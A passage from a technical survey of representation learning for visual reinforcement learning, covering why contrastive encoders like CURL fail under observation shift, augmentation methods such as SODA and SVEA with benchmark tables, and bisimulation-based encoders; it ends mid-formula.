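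The opposite mistake is to list too much. In the table above, colour distortion cut R² for the object's own hue to 0.10. That loss is useful if colour is only decoration, but it does harm when colour signals what the agent should do. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) also lists augmentations that destroy information among the reasons contrastive training fails to learn some features.

Suppose a lamp hangs above the cart's track. When the lamp is red, the reward is at position 1, and when it is green, the reward is at position 4. From position 2, the cart should move left under a red lamp and right under a green one. An encoder that is fully invariant to colour gives both situations the same code, so a policy that uses this code must move the cart the same way in both. If the two colours are equally common, the policy can be right only half the time, and more data or a larger network wouldn't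 help. In an agent like CURL, training the critic wouldn't restore the distinction either, because the critic trains on the same augmented images, and strong enough distortion would remove the lamp's colour from them.

Flipping an image left to right is a common augmentation in photograph classification, because a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. For the cart in front of a plain wall, flipping reverses the correct push, which is the same problem the mirrored camera caused. In reinforcement learning, therefore, whether an augmentation is safe depends on which actions the policy has to choose between.

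### Negatives that show the same state

CURL's negatives are the rest of the batch, so some of them may show the same state as the query. In the cart example, if the code records only position and four of the 16 negatives share the query's position, the positive and these four negatives each have a probability of 0.2. As the description of InfoNCE explains, the loss then pushes the positive's score up with a strength of 0.8 and each of the four negatives' scores down with a strength of 0.2. On average, three of the four have a different background from the query. The encoder can separate those three from the positive only by recording the background, so training encourages it to do so.

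These false negatives do much less harm if the pairs have repainted backgrounds. Nothing then systematically distinguishes the positive from the other images at the same position, so the pushes cancel out on average and the loss settles near log 5. The damage occurs when false negatives are combined with an irrelevant feature that the positive shares with the query.

Learning the task can make the problem worse, because once the cart has learned to stay at position 3, most of its stored experience shows that position. If every image in a batch shows it, position doesn't help identify the positive. A code that records only position then has a loss of log 17, or 2.83, compared with 1.61 for a code that records only the background. The two features were tied before, but training now clearly favors the background, which is the wrong one.

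Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove a general version of this. If the query, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE discards that feature, given infinitely many negatives and an assumption about how the features are distributed.

They also tested hard negatives, which are negatives whose current encodings are close to the query's. Their images varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders trained with easy negatives represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Using hard negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. The images were distinct, not repeated views of one state, so applying the result to an agent's stored experience is an inference, though the mechanism is the same. One practical response is to control which images share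 a batch, as the robot-learning method Invariance Co-training does.

### Easy features crowd out others

In the cart example, recording both features is always better than recording only one, but real encoders often record only one. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) placed two handwritten digits on a 112×112-pixel canvas, keeping one at 20×20 pixels and enlarging the other in steps. They trained an encoder on random crops using SimCLR, a contrastive method for photographs, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify each digit from the encoder's output.

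| Size of the larger digit | Small digit, contrastive encoder | Larger digit, contrastive encoder | Small digit, supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50×50 | 87.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 60×60 | 24.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 80×80 | 20.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scores about 17% on the small digit, so by the last row the contrastive encoder had learned almost nothing about it. A lower temperature helped somewhat, raising the last figure to 39.9%. The supervised encoder, trained on the same images, learned the small digit easily because predicting its labels required reading both digits. A contrastive encoder could similarly miss a small cart or gripper in front of a large, distinctive background.

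In another experiment, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra input channels that augmentation did not change. A few bits damaged what the encoder learned from the picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely, whatever the batch size or version of the contrastive loss.

With k random bits, a negative has the same number as the query with probability 1/2ᵏ, so a code that records only the number has a loss of about log(1 + N/2ᵏ), where N is the number of negatives. For CURL's 511 negatives, that is about 0.41 with 10 bits and 0.015 with 15 bits. With 15 bits, encoding the rest of the image can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.015. Chen and colleagues note that the batch has to grow exponentially with the number of bits, and that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion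 images. Frames of natural video probably differ from one another by far more than 15 bits, though those differences would be harder for a network to extract than a ready-made number.

Even fully minimising the loss may not prevent this. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for any given feature, some encoders that reach the minimum loss discard it and others preserve it. Their proof assumes that each feature varies continuously and could fill the whole sphere of codes by itself. In the cart example, four backgrounds can't distinguish 16 images, so encoding a second feature still lowers the loss. If one feature were rich enough to identify every image, encoding a second wouldn't lower the loss further.

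They found the same conflict in training. Across 33 encoders with different settings, those with a lower contrastive loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss could therefore mean choosing the worst one for a task that depends on shape.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy, implicit feature modification, moves each negative's code towards the query's and the positive's code away from it, within a fixed distance. This makes the features already in use less effective at identifying the positive. The encoder trains on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss from the altered codes, so it must use additional features to keep the second loss low. They report less feature suppression and better results on natural and medical images. For an agent facing observation shift, this solves only part of the problem, because the encoder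 becomes more likely to record the cart but no more likely to discard the background.

*Learning the Unlearned* mentions another remedy, adding a loss for reconstructing the image from the code, and notes that this takes too much computation for the largest models. Chen and colleagues found that the random bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction. But a code that can reconstruct the image has to describe the background too.

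### Pairs from time and from several cameras

An engineer can also pair two observations from the agent's own experience instead of editing images. Echchahed and Castro note that contrastive methods can define similarity by closeness in time as well as by visual transformations. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a representation to identify what comes later in a sequence. Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC) pairs an observation with one from a few steps later and also augments the images.

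Pairs of images taken at different times train the encoder to keep whatever is predictable from one moment to the next. This removes noise that changes at random on every step, but not a fixed background. Suppose the cart moves left, moves right or stays with equal probability, and the background is fixed within each episode. Two consecutive images then share 2 bits of information about the background but only 0.75 bits about position, because the position may change. Two crops of a single image share equal amounts of information about both.

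Time-Contrastive Networks, a method for learning from video of robots and people, can use several cameras. Two frames recorded at the same moment from different angles form a positive pair, and frames from other moments serve as negatives. This produces invariance to viewpoint, which edits of a single picture can't, and doesn't require a formula for the change. It requires synchronised cameras during training, and doesn't guarantee invariance to angles that no camera covered. The two frames also share the lighting and much of the scenery, so the representation can keep information about both. It may lose anything visible to only one camera.

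### When predicting the future is not enough

Even with perfect training, some of these objectives can discard what the agent needs. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examine three that maximise mutual information. Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and minimising InfoNCE raises a lower bound on it. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues call a code sufficient if any two states with the same code have the same best possible return for every action. This is stricter than requiring the same best action, and it guarantees that a standard algorithm can learn the optimal policy from the code. They assume that the data cover every state and that the objective is maximised exactly.

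The state-only objective, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), asks the code Zₜ to predict a later code without being told the action. CPC and ATC are of this type. Rakelly and colleagues show that it isn't sufficient, with an example that has four states and two equally likely actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states, one of which pays a reward, but the action that reaches the reward is different in each. Without the action, the two states make identical predictions. Merging them costs nothing under the objective, and an agent that plans with the merged states gets half the optimal return. (The toy cart escapes this problem, since each of its positions has its own pattern of likely next positions.)

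Rakelly and colleagues prove that the forward objective, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), which includes the action Aₜ, is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. The inverse objective, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), involves predicting which action led from one code to another. It isn't sufficient, because the code may omit things that the agent can't influence, such as the colour of a traffic light. Requiring the code to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't make the objective sufficient.

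To test whether this matters in practice, they trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play in a simple game in which a paddle catches falling fruit, then froze each encoder and trained an agent on its code. The encoder trained with the inverse objective represented the fruit poorly because the paddle doesn't control it, and agents using that encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action determines whether the gripper is open at the next step, so under random play its current state doesn't help predict its future state. A decoder using the state-only code could tell whether the gripper was open only about as well as chance, so the best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward objective worked in both versions.

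The differences grew when Rakelly and colleagues placed ten randomly coloured circles in the background at every step. Encoders trained on the insufficient objectives could represent the circles instead of the fruit or the gripper. An encoder trained on the forward objective can safely ignore circles that appear at random, but tracking them helps if they move predictably. It still learned a useful representation when the circles bounced around the screen, but the researchers expect that a more complex moving background could displace the fruit from the representation in a network of limited size. Including the action in the prediction makes the representation sufficient, but it doesn't teach the encoder which features are relevant to the task.

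### Stricter invariance, or a second part of the code

Several methods keep the engineer's pairs and try to use them better. Mitrovic and colleagues argue that minimising a contrastive loss doesn't by itself guarantee that a code generalises, so their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty. For each image, the similarity scores define a probability for every candidate match, and the penalty grows as these probabilities change with the augmentations. Ordinary InfoNCE only trains the image to be more similar to its positive than to the other candidates, whereas ReLIC also keeps its similarity to those candidates stable. On corrupted photographs, ReLIC's error was 4.9 percentage points lower than that of a supervised network. It also exceeded human scores on 51 of 57 Atari games, although those games don't test observation shift. The penalty enforces the engineer's chosen invariances more strictly but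 can't add new ones.

Another reply is to keep the varying features. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into an invariant block and a variant block. Matched pairs, such as two camera views of the same state, must agree only on the invariant block. A separate loss brings together the whole codes of observations that predict each other, and another term keeps the codes from collapsing to a constant. If colour turns out to matter, the variant block can still supply it.

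Hua and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct division under strong assumptions, including hidden variables with stationary Gaussian dynamics, a normalised code and known sizes for both blocks. Prediction determines the hidden state up to a rotation, which may still mix the blocks. For a matched pair, the difference between the two invariant blocks is A·Δ, where Δ is the change in the varying features and the matrix A measures how much those features leak into the invariant block. If the changes across all the pairs cover every direction, the invariant blocks can agree for every pair only if A is zero. Because the code is a rotation of the true state, the invariant features then cannot leak into the varying block either.

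That condition on the changes is a precise version of the problem of variations that the chosen pairs leave out. If the camera angle and the lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the method can't distinguish that combination from information that matters.

The experiments used two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and picking one up, with policies trained to imitate 800 successful runs per task. The table gives success rates in normal conditions and after a change of camera. R3M is an existing vision network for robots, and LeJEPA learns by prediction without dividing the code.

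| Input to the policy | Push, normal | Push, new camera | Pick, normal | Pick, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 98.0% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| R3M | 97.7% | 48.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| LeJEPA | 67.3% | 25.0% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| SplitJEPA, invariant block | 99.3% | 71.5% | 45.0% | 30.3% |
| SplitJEPA, both blocks | 99.3% | 75.3% | 46.3% | 27.7% |

Hua and colleagues trained SplitJEPA on matched views from a base camera and a side camera, so viewpoint was one of the differences it was trained to ignore. When they removed the loss on matched pairs, success at pushing under a new camera fell while normal performance stayed high, which suggests that the pairs account for much of the gain.

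Adding the variant block made little difference. The gaps between the last two rows are smaller than the variation between runs, and neither task seems to depend on the features that the invariant block leaves out. A task like the cart with the coloured lamp would test the variant block better. It would also show the drawback of using that block, because the proof of robustness covers only policies that read the invariant block alone, and a policy that reads the lamp's colour from the variant block can react to every other change recorded there.

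## How do contrastive agents perform when the scene changes?

CURL's own experiments never changed the scene, but Hansen and Wang tested CURL on DMControl-GB. In this benchmark, an agent trains in one clean scene and then acts in scenes with new colours or backgrounds, with no further training. They ran CURL, RAD and their own method, SODA, in one code base with the same 11-layer encoder and the same crop from 100×100 to 84×84 pixels. RAD here is SAC trained on crops, so it differs from CURL only in lacking the contrastive loss. The table gives average scores over five runs, out of a possible 1,000, for the harder colour setting (color_hard) and the easier video setting (video_easy).

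| Task | CURL, colours | RAD, colours | SODA, colours | CURL, video | RAD, video | SODA, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 445 | 400 | 692 | 556 | 606 | 768 |
| Walker, stand | 662 | 644 | 893 | 852 | 745 | 955 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 454 | 590 | 805 | 404 | 373 | 758 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 231 | 541 | 949 | 316 | 481 | 875 |
| Finger, spin | 691 | 667 | 793 | 502 | 400 | 695 |
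| Average | 497 | 568 | 826 | 526 | 521 | 810 |

CURL beats RAD in six of the ten comparisons and loses in four, while SODA beats both in all ten. Some of CURL's wins over RAD are small compared with the variation between runs. On the finger task with random colours, CURL leads by 24 points, but RAD's standard deviation is 154. CURL's two losses on ball-in-cup are much larger, at 310 and 165 points, so RAD has the higher average over all ten comparisons. The contrastive loss therefore adds about as little to cropping under observation shift as it did in Li and colleagues' clean scenes.

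In video_hard, where a video replaces the whole background, CURL falls to 58 on walker-walk and RAD to 56, while SODA scores 381. CURL had reached 902 on this task in Srinivas and colleagues' clean tests, which used a different network. On walker-stand, CURL scores 45, RAD 231 and SODA 771.

### Why crops don't help here

In DMControl-GB, every negative has the same background as the query, so the loss doesn't reward CURL for encoding the background. But CURL's crops leave the colours and the background unchanged, so they don't train the encoder to ignore changes in either.

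Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguish two assumptions behind augmentation in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that altering the image leaves the best action unchanged, which is enough to make learning faster. The second is that the altered images include the kind of variety expected at test time, which narrows the gap between training and test. Crops meet the first condition but fail the second when colours or backgrounds change.

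A study of what happens inside the encoder makes the failure easier to understand. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simple platform game with a fixed appearance and then froze its encoder. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training codes varied most. Then they held the game's state still and changed only the background, the agent's texture or the number of lookalike characters. Nearly all the resulting change in the codes lay along the ten leading training directions. So a new background didn't show up in some unused part of the code that the policy could disregard. It changed the same numbers that normally tell the policy where things are. (The encoder came from an ordinary agent, and CURL's may behave differently.)

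### How SODA works

SODA (soft data augmentation) uses strong augmentations to train the encoder but not the policy.

1. Update SAC twice, each time on 128 stored steps. The images have the usual random crop and no stronger alteration.
2. Draw 256 stored observations. Keep each plain observation o and make a strongly altered copy o′.
3. Pass o′ through the encoder that the policy uses, then through a small network called the projection, which outputs 100 numbers. A second small network, the predictor, turns these into a prediction ẑ.
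4. Pass the plain o through slowly updated copies of the encoder and the projection to get the target z*.
5. Scale ẑ and z* to length 1 and compute the squared distance between them, L = ‖ ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z*/‖z*‖ ‖². Adjust the encoder, the projection and the predictor to lower it, but leave the slow copies alone.
6. Move the slow copies 0.5% of the way towards the current weights.

The loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. It uses no negatives, so it never pushes apart two images of the same state. After training, the agent keeps only the encoder and the policy.

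The target always comes from a plain image, the kind the policy trains on. If the encoder learns to give an altered image the same features as its plain original, the policy can handle that image without having trained on it. But the SODA loss constrains the encoder only loosely. The encoder here outputs 32×21×21 (14,112) numbers, and the loss compares only the 100 that the projection and predictor compute from them. The projection could discard traces of the background that remain in the encoder's output, where the policy can still react to them, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the policy receives invariant features.

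Hansen and Wang also trained SAC directly on strongly altered images, without SODA's loss, which shows how much of the gain comes from the alteration alone. On video_easy, RAD, which only crops images, averaged 521, SAC trained on images blended with photographs averaged 743, and SODA with the same blending averaged 810. About three-quarters of SODA's lead over RAD thus came from blending in photographs instead of only cropping, and the rest came from keeping the blended images out of policy training. On walker-stand, SAC trained on the blended images scored slightly higher than SODA, 960 to 955.

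### Convolution or overlay?

Those blended images come from random overlay, an alteration that Hansen and Wang introduced. It averages the observation with a photograph ε, drawn at random from a collection of 1.8 million pictures of places:

o′ = 0.5 o + 0.5 ε.

They compared it with random convolution, which passes the observation through a single network layer with random weights. This changes the colours and fine texture of the whole picture but leaves the shapes in place.

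| Task, video_easy | SODA with convolution | SODA with overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 635 | 768 |
| Walker, stand | 903 | 955 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 474 | 758 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 539 | 875 |
| Finger, spin | 363 | 695 |

Both columns use the same training loss, but overlay scores higher on every task. On the finger task, SODA with convolution scores below CURL's 502. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation. It can't add a tree or a doorway to an empty sky, so an encoder trained with it gets no practice with unfamiliar shapes. Overlay adds both new shapes and new colours. It also did about as well as convolution on random colours, although a scene with a photograph laid over it looks nothing like a recoloured one.

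Later work mostly agrees. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that convolution does better on color_hard and overlay does better on both video settings. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) tried both in an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. With convolution, the agent handled colour changes well, but its scores dropped sharply on video backgrounds. They still describe their method as robust regardless of the alteration, because its scores stayed high overall. The drop on video is probably more useful than the overall result to someone who expects a particular kind of shift.

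The wrong alteration can also do harm. In Hansen and Wang's simulated robot task, an arm pushes a cube to a target. In the training scene, SODA with convolution scored 14.4, about the same as SAC with crops, at 14.5. When the scene's colours were randomised, SODA with convolution scored 1.4 and SAC with crops scored 7.2. SODA with overlay scored 21.3 in the training scene and 18.0 with random colours. The tests also varied the camera, the lighting and the textures, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop.

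Overlay works partly because its designers guessed well what kind of images the agent would need to ignore. Photographs of places share many shapes and textures with natural video, so the agent gets plenty of practice at ignoring similar images, even though it never sees the test videos during training.

### Strong alterations can destabilise training

SODA keeps strong alterations out of policy training because they can ruin training. SAC trained directly on random convolution averaged 277 on video_easy, far below the average with plain crops. Hansen and Wang also trained one SAC agent on the same distribution of random colours used for testing, which gave it an apparent advantage. Both agents either failed to learn the tasks or settled on poor policies. On the two walker tasks, adding SODA's loss to an agent trained on convolved images helped considerably, but training the policy on plain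 images worked better.

The instability arises partly because the critic's target includes its own estimate of the next observation's value. If the next image is heavily altered, that estimate may be badly wrong. The critic then learns the error as part of the current image's value, and the error can spread to earlier steps.

Hansen, Su and Wang published SVEA in 2021. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, SVEA alters the images whose values the critic is learning to predict, but not the images used to compute the targets. The critic learns to give altered images the right values without the alteration adding noise to its targets. In the 2026 paper's tables, SVEA averages 889 on color_hard, compared with 826 for SODA. Strong alterations can therefore be used in reinforcement learning itself,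 provided that the targets are computed from unaltered images.

Observation shift is still a problem. Park and colleagues' agent predicts several steps ahead, so an error in the first code can grow with each prediction. They give half the images in every batch a small random shift and the other half the same kind of shift plus an overlay. The predictions have to match codes from images that were only shifted. A second loss, adapted from SODA, brings the codes of overlaid images closer to those of shifted ones. On two control tasks, this agent averaged 823 under various observation shifts. Too much alteration was worse than too little. The agent averaged 690 with only small shifts, 516 with a shift and an overlay on every image, and 399 with overlays alone.

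On two robot-arm tasks with more severe visual changes, the order was different. The agent trained only on small shifts did worst, with 47% of the full method's score, while the agent trained only on overlays reached 62%. The split batch was the best choice in both cases, but how much the score drops without strong alterations depends on how severe the test is.

### The best results since SVEA

Wang and colleagues compare ten methods on the same five DMControl-GB tasks. The averages below follow from their scores for the individual tasks.

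| Method | Main idea | color_hard | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Match altered images to plain ones | 826 | 807 | 428 |
| SVEA | Alter the critic's inputs but not its targets | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | Use an encoder pretrained on photographs | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | Mask pixels that don't affect the decision | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | Separate relevant from irrelevant features | 924 | 900 | 703 |

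(Wang and colleagues give SODA 312 on walker-walk in video_hard, where Hansen and Wang had reported 381. Using the original figure would raise SODA's average in that setting to 442.)

None of these five methods uses a contrastive loss with negatives. Their scores are close on video_easy, but on video_hard the best method is 320 points ahead of SODA. T2RD, Wang and colleagues' method, scores highest on nine of the 15 combinations of task and setting. SGQN, from 2022, still has a higher average than T2RD on video_hard, largely because it scores 739 on walker-walk, where T2RD scores 444.

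T2RD divides the code into a content part and a style part, and the policy receives only the content. Each altered image is made by overlay or convolution, with equal probability. One loss trains the model to match the content of the altered image to that of the plain image. Another trains it to rebuild the plain image's features from the altered image's content and the plain image's style, which fails if the content still carries traces of the alteration. A third trains it to predict the next content from the current content and the action. Wang and colleagues added this third loss because irrelevant features, such as the agent's shadow, can survive every alteration. But prediction may not remove a shadow, because a shadow moves predictably with the body that casts it, and is in that way similar to the bouncing circles in Rakelly and colleagues' experiments.

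Another recent approach changes the image instead of the agent's encoder. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that their method averages 797 on video_hard and 806 on color_hard, while SMG, which reconstructs the foreground and background in separate branches, averages 749 and 697. These figures can't be ranked against the table above because Fang and colleagues appear to use a different set of five tasks, without ball-in-cup, and their average for SGQN on video_hard is 590 instead of 748.

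ACO-MoE repairs each frame and blanks out its background before the controller sees it. A network learns to do this from pairs of altered and clean frames, with foreground masks from SAM 3.1, an existing image-segmentation model. This is supervised mapping, with a clean picture of the foreground as the predefined space. The training pairs include colour and video distractions from DMControl-GB, so its scores don't measure zero-shot performance on an unforeseen kind of shift. Most of the benefit comes from removing the background. The average return on video_hard fell by 57.4% without the loss that trains the mask, and by 10.5% without the loss that trains the repair.

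*From Observations to Events* (2026) trained an agent without pairs of plain and altered images, then tested it on DMC-GB2, a successor to DMControl-GB. The agent slightly outperformed SADA, a leading method that depends on such pairs. The paper attributes this to a component that divides experience into events and filters out irrelevant ones. If the result holds up in other settings, the way an agent models change over time may reduce the need for designers to choose suitable alterations.

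### Encoders trained on photographs

PIE-G uses an encoder already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of learning one from a single clean scene, and keeps it frozen while the policy learns. On video_hard, PIE-G scores much higher than SVEA on three tasks, with 600 against 385 on walker-walk, 786 against 403 on ball-in-cup, and 762 against 335 on finger-spin. On cartpole, PIE-G and SVEA are nearly level on video_hard, at 401 and 393, but PIE-G scores well below SVEA on video_easy, at 587 against 782.

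Newer agents often use DINOv2, a vision network trained on a very large set of photographs to match the outputs of another copy of itself. According to *GIRL* (2026), DINOv2's summary of an image changes little when the background changes but sharply when the body's posture changes, as a control agent needs. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) tested a planning agent with changed backgrounds. Its success fell by an average of 29.4% with an encoder trained from scratch but rose by 3.1% with DINOv2. Both versions of the agent also had a second encoder trained to group states that behave alike, so the result isn't due to DINOv2 alone.

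DINOv2's features aren't invariant by themselves. Zelezetsky and colleagues found that mild to moderate visual changes shift its codes much as they shift those of an encoder trained on the task. Its features may also lack information that a task needs. *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control*, a 2025 paper on pretrained features for control, tested DINOv2 on five DeepMind Control tasks, where it scored 87.6% on walker-stand but 27.1% on cheetah-run and 22.5% on reacher-easy. Those weren't tests of observation shift, so distractors don't explain the low scores. The paper attributes such weaknesses to features that weren't learned for a particular task.

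### Where contrastive losses survive

Dr. G, the method in *Dream to Generalize* (2025), trains a world model with two contrastive losses. One matches a slightly altered view of an observation with a strongly altered one, and the other matches the codes the model predicts with the codes of what the agent then observes. In video_hard, Dr. G beat all its baselines, including CURL and SODA, on all six tasks. A contrastive agent can therefore handle video backgrounds much better than CURL if its pairs include strong alterations.

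Dr. G does less well against newer competitors. Park and colleagues retested it on six control tasks under seven kinds of shift, including moving lights and displaced cameras, with ten runs per method. Dr. G averaged 624, SVEA averaged 726, and Park and colleagues' own method, VIGOR, averaged 778. DreamerV3, a general-purpose world model with no special mechanism for handling visual changes, averaged 635. *DeGuV* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, also keeps a contrastive loss but adds depth images, which vary less than colour images when a scene's appearance changes.

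Park and colleagues also replaced VIGOR's SODA-style loss with CURL's, and the agent did worse under most kinds of shift. The drop could come from the contrastive loss or from the image pairs, which changed too. The original loss matched overlaid images to shifted ones, while the CURL version compared two slightly shifted views. A fair test would use the same overlaid images with both losses.

Scores dropped sharply for all nine agents tested when the camera was rotated, and none kept reliable control. Small shifts and overlays don't change the angle from which the camera sees the body.

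## How can rewards and dynamics decide what the encoder ignores?

An encoder trained on crops or overlays learns to ignore only what its designer thought to vary. The agent's experience can also provide evidence of what to ignore, without anyone listing the irrelevant features in advance. If two images lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does next, the difference between them can't matter to the task, and the encoder can safely give them the same code. This applies to a rotated camera as much as to a new background, as long as the agent has experience of both.

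### Bisimulation

Bisimulation makes this rule exact. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use the standard definition. A way of sorting states into groups is a bisimulation if any two states sᵢ and sⱼ in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

R(sᵢ, a) = R(sⱼ, a), and

P(G | sᵢ, a) = P(G | sⱼ, a) for every group G.

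R is the immediate reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group G. Each image counts as a separate state here, so the toy cart has 16 states, one for each combination of position and background.

For the cart, grouping starts with the rewards, which separate the four images of position 3 from the other twelve. Among those twelve, a push to the right leads to position 3 only from position 2, and a push to the left leads there only from position 4, so the twelve split into positions 1, 2 and 4. The splitting stops there because images that differ only in background earn the same rewards and lead to the same groups. The result is one group per position, the code that was both invariant and sufficient in the original example. Colour distortion erased the colour of the lamp that showed where the reward was, but this procedure would keep it.

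Freed and colleagues point out that putting every image in its own group also satisfies the definition. Only the coarsest bisimulation, the one with the fewest groups, discards everything irrelevant.

### From groups to distances

Exact groups are fragile, since a reward difference of 0.001 is enough to separate two states. The bisimulation metric replaces them with a distance:

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [ |R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + γ · W₁( P(· | sᵢ, a), P(· | sⱼ, a) ) ].

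W₁ is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the lowest cost of turning one probability distribution over next states into the other by moving probability between states. The cost of moving between two states is d itself, so the definition is recursive. If every action has a single certain outcome, W₁ is simply the distance between the two next states. (Zhang and colleagues state the metric with weights 1 − c and c in front of the two parts. With c = γ, this multiplies every distance by 1 − γ and changes nothing else.)

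Suppose an action earns 1.0 in one state and 0.6 in another, the resulting next states are 0.5 apart, and the discount factor is 0.9. If no other action gives a larger value, the distance between the two states is (1.0 − 0.6) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85. Two images of the cart at the same position in front of different backgrounds have equal rewards now and at every later step, so the distance between them is 0.

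The metric preserves differences between the cart's positions. Position 3 is at distance 10 from every other position, because staying there earns 1 more per step forever. Any two of the remaining positions are 9 apart. Positions 2 and 4 have the same optimal return, but the metric separates them because a push to the right leads to the reward from only one of them. In general, the optimal returns of two states differ by no more than the distance between them.

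### Deep Bisimulation for Control

An agent that learns from images can't compute this metric because it doesn't know the dynamics and can't try every action. Zhang and colleagues' method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), uses stored experience to estimate the metric's distances and trains the encoder so that distances between codes match these estimates.

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the replay buffer, and pair each transition i with another one, j, by shuffling the batch.
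2. Encode the two observations as zᵢ and zⱼ.
3. Use a learned dynamics model to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next code from each current code and the action the agent took.
4. Add the difference in rewards to the discounted distance between the two predictions. This sum is the target.
5. Adjust the encoder to lower J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂ )².

Here ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. W₂ is a variant of W₁ with a simple formula for Gaussians. W₂² is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the square roots of the covariances. The target stays fixed during the encoder's update. DBC also updates SAC and the dynamics model in turn, and the critic's errors help train the encoder.

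If two codes are 1.20 apart and their target distance is 0.85, the loss is 0.35², or about 0.12, and the update moves them closer. If they were 0.50 apart, the update would move them further apart. Every pair has a numerical target distance, whereas InfoNCE sorts pairs into positives and negatives.

Without the maximum over actions, the metric can fail to separate states that require different actions. Under the best policy, the cart moves right from position 2 and left from position 4. In both cases it earns nothing on that step and arrives at position 3, so a metric based only on this policy assigns the two positions a distance of 0. An encoder that matched the metric perfectly would merge them, even though they require opposite pushes. DBC's other losses discourage this merging, because the critic and the dynamics model both have to predict the result of a push to the right.

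The policy can also stop the encoder from ignoring distractors. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy-dependent metric ignores distractors if the policy does, but may not otherwise. If the cart agent pushes left whenever it sees a forest, images of the same cart position lead to different rewards depending on the background, so the metric separates them.

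Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much merging nearly bisimilar states can change optimal values. If each merged group has radius ε and the learned distances are wrong by at most L, the change is at most 2(ε + L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). With γ and c both 0.9, this is 200(ε + L). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only when ε + L is below 0.05. L is the worst error over all pairs of states, which nobody can measure for a network that takes images as input.

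### DBC against video

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on DeepMind Control tasks with plain backgrounds, drifting coloured circles or natural videos. Their contrastive baseline had the same architecture as DBC but used contrastive predictive coding instead of the bisimulation loss, so it was not CURL. They report learning curves from ten runs per method. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than the contrastive and reconstruction baselines. They also trained DBC with the circles and tested it on video without further training. From the result, they concluded that its encoder had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained.

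In a simulated highway task with realistic images, DBC drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and next codes. The contrastive agent again did much worse than DBC. But DBC's crashes were harder than DeepMDP's, and there were only three runs per method.

These results don't carry over well to other backgrounds. Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, reran DBC's published code with two training videos from DAVIS, the collection used in the Distracting Control Suite. On the five tasks with results for both sets of videos, DBC averaged 472 with the original driving videos and 193 with the DAVIS videos. Across all six tasks in the suite, DBC averaged 190 and CURL averaged 593.

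The original videos may have been an easy test. Luo and colleagues note that studies of this kind, including DBC's, mostly used greyscale video. In their own experiments, plain SAC, which has no special defence against distractors, did not perform significantly worse with greyscale video than with a clean background.

### VIBES: prediction instead of distances

Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, aims for the groups themselves and doesn't estimate distances. It replaces the part of Dreamer that learns a model of the environment by reconstructing images. VIBES trains an encoder, a dynamics model p and a reward model to maximise the average of

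Σₜ { log [ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(zₜ | all earlier codes, observations and actions) ] + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ) }.

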